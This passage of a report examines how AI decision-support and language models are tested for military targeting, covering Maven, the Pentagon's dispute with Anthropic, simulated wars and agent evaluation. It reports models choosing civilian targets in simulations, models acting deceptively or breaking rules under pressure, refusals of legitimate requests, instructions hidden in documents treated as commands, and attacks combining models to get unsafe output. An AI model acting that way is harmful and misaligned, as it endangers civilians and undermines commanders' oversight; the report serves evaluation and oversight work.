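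The same distinction applies to test officials. Before the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, tests had revealed problems with identifying aircraft, and the Army did not fix them. Testers who report a fault have done their job, and responsibility should pass to whoever fields the system anyway. If testers could be liable for every later failure, they might refuse to approve anything or leave doubtful results out of their reports. Dividing liability fairly would require dated test reports, the conditions of each test, a list of known faults, proof of who received that list, and a signed reason for every waiver.

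### The September 2026 testimony

All these views give some weight to the person who approves a strike. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to keep people in control. AI now plays a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. The critics' concern went beyond weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so it also applies to decision support like Maven.

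The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* appears to describe this hearing. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. Their warning is consistent with the experiments in which many people abandoned a right answer after bad advice. It is also consistent with the pace of the war in Iran, where US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was ten times as many as they could process before Maven, according to Just Security. But neither the experiments nor the pace shows how often reviewers approved a wrong target in Iran, and the Pentagon has not published that figure.

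A bill proposed in July 2026 by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett would go beyond approval by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), limits this duty to five years and requires procedures to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the bill covers any use of force that involves an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", so it would probably cover strikes planned with Maven.

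The extra work would be manageable. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets a day would take about 167 hours, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Choosing the source for the checks is harder, because the mistake at Minab came from the official target database, which is not AI.

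## Language models and AI agents in targeting

Large language models and AI agents are much harder to test than image classifiers. Precision and recall suit software that picks from a short list of labels, such as "launcher" or "lorry", but a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, produces text. Military staff can ask it to summarise intelligence reports, compare plans or draft orders. An AI agent, usually built around such a model, carries out several steps towards a goal, often with software tools and a memory of its earlier work.

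### Testing software that writes

If a model summarises ten reports about a vehicle but leaves out the one that describes the vehicle as an ambulance, the summary will mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Testers cannot score a summary against a single correct label, so experts have to decide in advance what a good one must contain, and someone has to check each summary against their list.

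Checking thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on judges that assess agents' work. In the first benchmark to compare such judges with expert ratings, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the scoring instructions without altering their meaning could also change a verdict. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certifying a system.

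The wording of a question can also change a model's summary. "What military activity is there at this building?" can lead to a different summary from "What is this building used for?", so testers need to try many phrasings, including those that tired staff would use. A model may also treat an instruction hidden in a report as a command from its user.

A model can give different answers to the same question about the same documents, even at settings that users expect to remove all randomness. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. It may always get the same 90 right, or it may have a 90% chance of getting each question right. Testers can't tell which from a single run. If they ask each question five times, the consistent model will get the same 90 right every time, while the erratic one will get only about 59 right all five times (100 × 0.9⁵). Testers can warn users about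 the consistent model's ten weak points, but they can't do the same for the erratic model because it may fail on any question.

Suppliers also replace their models often. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the new model before operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The procedure is sensible, but the Pentagon aims to adopt the best commercial models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for it.

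### Claude and the Maven Smart System

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. An appeals court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) states that the Pentagon first used it that year "in connection with various military operations". In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists a classified arrangement, involving Amazon's cloud service and Palantir, for purposes that included summarising intelligence. Drinkall could only infer at the time that Maven itself used language models.

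A little more is now known about the use of language models in targeting. Claude can summarise documents inside Maven. With language models, Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, or about one every 17 seconds, though other improvements to the system may account for part of that speed.

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, so staff could keep using Claude during the early part of the war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote what Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote about AI tools on 11 March. In the quoted remarks, which do not name Claude, he said the tools could turn hours or days of work "into seconds", but that people would always make the final decisions.

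It is unclear how many target assessments in Iran relied on text that Claude wrote, or whether a Claude summary played any part in the strike on the Minab school. Anthropic could not answer these questions from its own records, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov records for each one. Only the military and its contractors could reconstruct how staff used the model.

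### Who judges reliability

Trump's order followed a dispute over two uses of Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In a January email, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", not from doubts about the Pentagon's operational expertise.

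Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. The Pentagon holds that the military decides how to fight within the law. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

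Anthropic had trained Claude and studied its failures, while the Pentagon knew the missions and ran its own tests. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could reasonably say that its own process should decide. Anthropic could answer that a developer should not have to supply a product for a task it expects the product to fail at. Neither side appears to have published a failure rate for Claude in an autonomous weapon, and without one outsiders cannot tell whose judgment was better.

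The Pentagon's best practical objection to Anthropic's usage limits was about how it would get exceptions to them. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time. That would be unworkable in a fast-moving battle. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond its usage limits. Those limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

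After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation on 27 August, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

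Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. But a model can refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Testers can measure this risk before deployment by giving a model several hundred legitimate military requests and counting the refusals.

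Unpredictability was also an issue in court. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could justify labeling the company a supply risk. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports that the third, Karen Henderson, called the label "a spectacular overreach". In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If so, unpredictability is a reason to test every language model carefully before using it in a weapon, including whichever one replaces Claude.

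Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough. Lin's decision addressed free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the law that Hegseth had used, while the appeals court considered whether the designation was reasonable. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had already reported in September that the Pentagon's classified AI work would soon run on other companies' models.

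A supplier and a military could avoid some disputes about a model's reliability by agreeing in advance on how to test it. The supplier would disclose the model's known weaknesses, the military would specify the mission and conditions, and both would accept a maximum failure rate before an independent team ran the trials. Such a test would not resolve Anthropic's objection that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

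### Simulated wars

Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, ran 90 simulated wars to measure how language models choose targets. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, all available in 2025. Each simulation had six invented countries in an air conflict, all controlled by copies of the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, and another prompt summarised the results for the next turn. Each model played ten simulations in each of three settings: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

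Half of the 30 actions were strikes, with five on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or power station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp. Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes and estimated the civilian deaths from each type by averaging three historical attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as five deaths and one on a hospital as 210.

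| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two thirds | About a third | About a sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

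GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all chose some civilian targets, and their strikes became more harmful as the simulations went on. The region had little effect on civilian strikes. LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than the other two models to choose at least one civilian target. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance, since each model had only 30 simulations. Gemini-2.5 chose at least one civilian target in five of its 30 simulations, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 35%.

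In each simulation, six countries make three choices in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252. Choosing at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose them far less often than it would have by chance, though a commander would want none. Drinkall did not compare the models with human players, and acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the actions they could choose were strikes.

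Civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 chose about 27, all in five simulations, or about five in each. The averages for the other two models were similar, at about five for LLaMA-3.1 and four or five for GPT-4o. The models therefore differed mainly in how many simulations included civilian strikes, and much less in the number of strikes in each of those simulations. Retaliation is one possible reason for the clusters, since the countries reacted to each other. Testers could check this by examining the turn before each simulation's first civilian strike.

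The average number of expected deaths per strike can mislead when used alone. If a model strikes one railway station (30 expected deaths) and then ten bridges (five each), the expected total rises from 30 to 80, but the average falls from 30 to about seven. Dual-use strikes are also hard to interpret, since attacking a bridge that carries military supplies may be lawful.

Other researchers have asked models to carry out openly unlawful attacks and counted the refusals. Drinkall's method can reveal a different weakness, because a model that would refuse an order to bomb a hospital may still choose a hospital from a list. But the list makes the task easier than real targeting, since it gives every target's true type. At Minab, the official database described a school as a military site, so even a model that scored perfectly in these simulations could have recommended the strike on it.

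The simulations also can't show how a model would advise a human commander, or how often staff would follow its advice. They are dated too, because suppliers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones. However, Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which newer generations of models were not reliably safer, and many leading models broke rules or acted deceptively under pressure to produce a result. The simulations would have to be rerun with current models to find out how those models choose targets.

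### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues asked whether existing test methods could support such a promise. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They also interviewed about a dozen experts.

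Richard and colleagues then compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents. An agent may remember earlier sessions, change its priorities, gain new tools, devise actions nobody listed, choose its own sources, vary more with every step, and delegate to other agents. The researchers found that these properties weaken all eight assumptions. The examples below come from their hypothetical scenarios.

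| What existing tests assume | How an agent could break the assumption | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two unit transfers look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected an hour before it moves | A narrow, declared role for the agent, and checks on each step as well as the result |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | An agent tracking ships chooses which sensors to query, and so affects what it misses | A record of where and when the agent got each input |
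| The connected systems stay the same | An ally's system joins the network with its own rules of engagement | Rules that block forbidden actions as they arise, and new tests after the network changes |
| Repeated trials measure one stable process | Two staffs enter the same problem and get different plans | Many runs from an identical start, to measure normal variation |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the software | An agent passes its own guesses to the next shift as if they were observations | Regular comparison with a frozen copy of the tested system |
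| The objective stays fixed | An agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent | Logs and replays that help to trace the cause |
| Parts that work separately also work together | Supply, strike and intelligence plans are each sound but assume different timetables | Tests of the whole group of agents, including deliberately planted faults |
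| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive so fast that approval becomes routine | Counts of rejected recommendations, with the reasons |

It is easy to underestimate how much an agent's behavior varies between runs. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of following the usual course, the agent will follow that course throughout in only about 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). A different course isn't necessarily wrong, but testers have to judge it separately. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 runs without a failure, or about 100 hours at 20 minutes per run, and the result applies only to the memory the agent started with.

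Lin found in the San Francisco ruling that a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade by itself. An agent built around that model could still behave differently after a month, because it would be working from a month of notes stored in its memory. Version control would record no change, and nothing would prompt a new test.

Richard and colleagues trace the problem to the argument that connects evidence with a claim. A navy might claim that its agent rarely loses track of friendly ships, and support this with 500 successful simulator runs that began with an empty memory. Even if the evidence is sound, the claim about service at sea also needs an argument that a full memory makes no difference, and that argument may be false.

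One proposed solution is to make narrower claims, such as one about a planning agent with a fixed set of tools in a defined type of operation. Test results would expire after a set time or a measured change in the agent's behaviour, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Some evidence would have to come from use, so approval would have to be reconsidered as the agent was used. This plan is reasonable, but military staff would have to monitor the agent and withdraw it when the test results expired, even in the middle of a campaign.

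Testing every step an agent takes would also catch mistakes that don't show in a good final answer. The organisers of the DASH trials reported the quality of finished plans. With an agent, testers would also need to know whether it did anything forbidden to reach a valid plan, such as opening a restricted database. They could also give the agent written rules about which actions need permission, and have separate software block violations.

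The evidence on groups of agents is less direct. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models that each gave unsafe answers less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve military software, but it shows that testing models separately can badly understate the risk of combining them. Groups are also difficult to measure, and in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

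Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solutions. Many of the techniques they recommend come from recent papers and have not been tried in military command. Their study is therefore more useful for deciding what testers should ask than for estimating how often fielded agents fail. They also leave to future research the assessment of human supervision, the safeguard that Admiral Cooper and other officials emphasise most.

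### Six functions and one building

Commanders also need a way to judge decision-support software without running hundreds of trials. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, define such software by six functions. It takes in data, generates information for particular users, lets them build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares a common body of knowledge, and connects to existing systems. A commander can ask whether a product performs each function, though the definition doesn't set a threshold for acceptable performance.

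In an invented example, staff ask a language model to summarise 12 documents about a building. An old database entry lists it as a barracks, and three later reports repeat that entry without verification. The newest document, from an aid organisation, reports that a clinic has moved in. The model writes, "Several sources identify the building as a barracks. One report mentions medical activity." Both sentences are accurate, but the "several sources" all depend on one old entry.

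| Function | Question for the commander | What could go wrong here |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Did the software receive every relevant document? | The clinic report is in another unit's spreadsheet |
| Generate | Does the summary show dates, disagreements and original sources? | Three copies look like independent confirmation |
| Enable | What does each user's display leave out? | An officer has hidden the field for civilian use |
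| Automate | Does doubt survive when software fills in a form? | "Identified as a barracks" becomes "barracks" |
| Share | Can others tell that the text is a summary? | Another section cites it as a new source |
| Interface | Do corrections reach the original database? | Someone confirms the clinic, but the old entry remains |

Testers could build this case into an exercise and run the request 20 times. If three of the summaries omitted the clinic, the estimated omission rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. They would then repeat the test with other wordings, such as a request for "military activity" at the building. Combining several answers to the same question might reduce random omissions, but would not help if the wording led the model to leave out the clinic every time.

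The simplest safeguard is for an officer to open the newest document and the oldest one on which the military label depends. At two minutes per document, this takes four minutes, while opening all 12 would take 24. The check would reveal the conflict in this case, but not if the clinic report had never reached the system, which is a realistic risk. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing software in the two military processes they studied, ammunition supply and air mission planning. Much of the data was in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

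They recommend placing data and evaluation teams at major commands, where the evaluation teams could run tests like the one above. They also recommend deploying new tools during real operations so that users can tell developers what goes wrong. This feedback is useful for a supply tool, because a unit that runs out of ammunition will report it. It is much less dependable when a summary omits a clinic, because the staff who approved the strike may never learn what was in the building.
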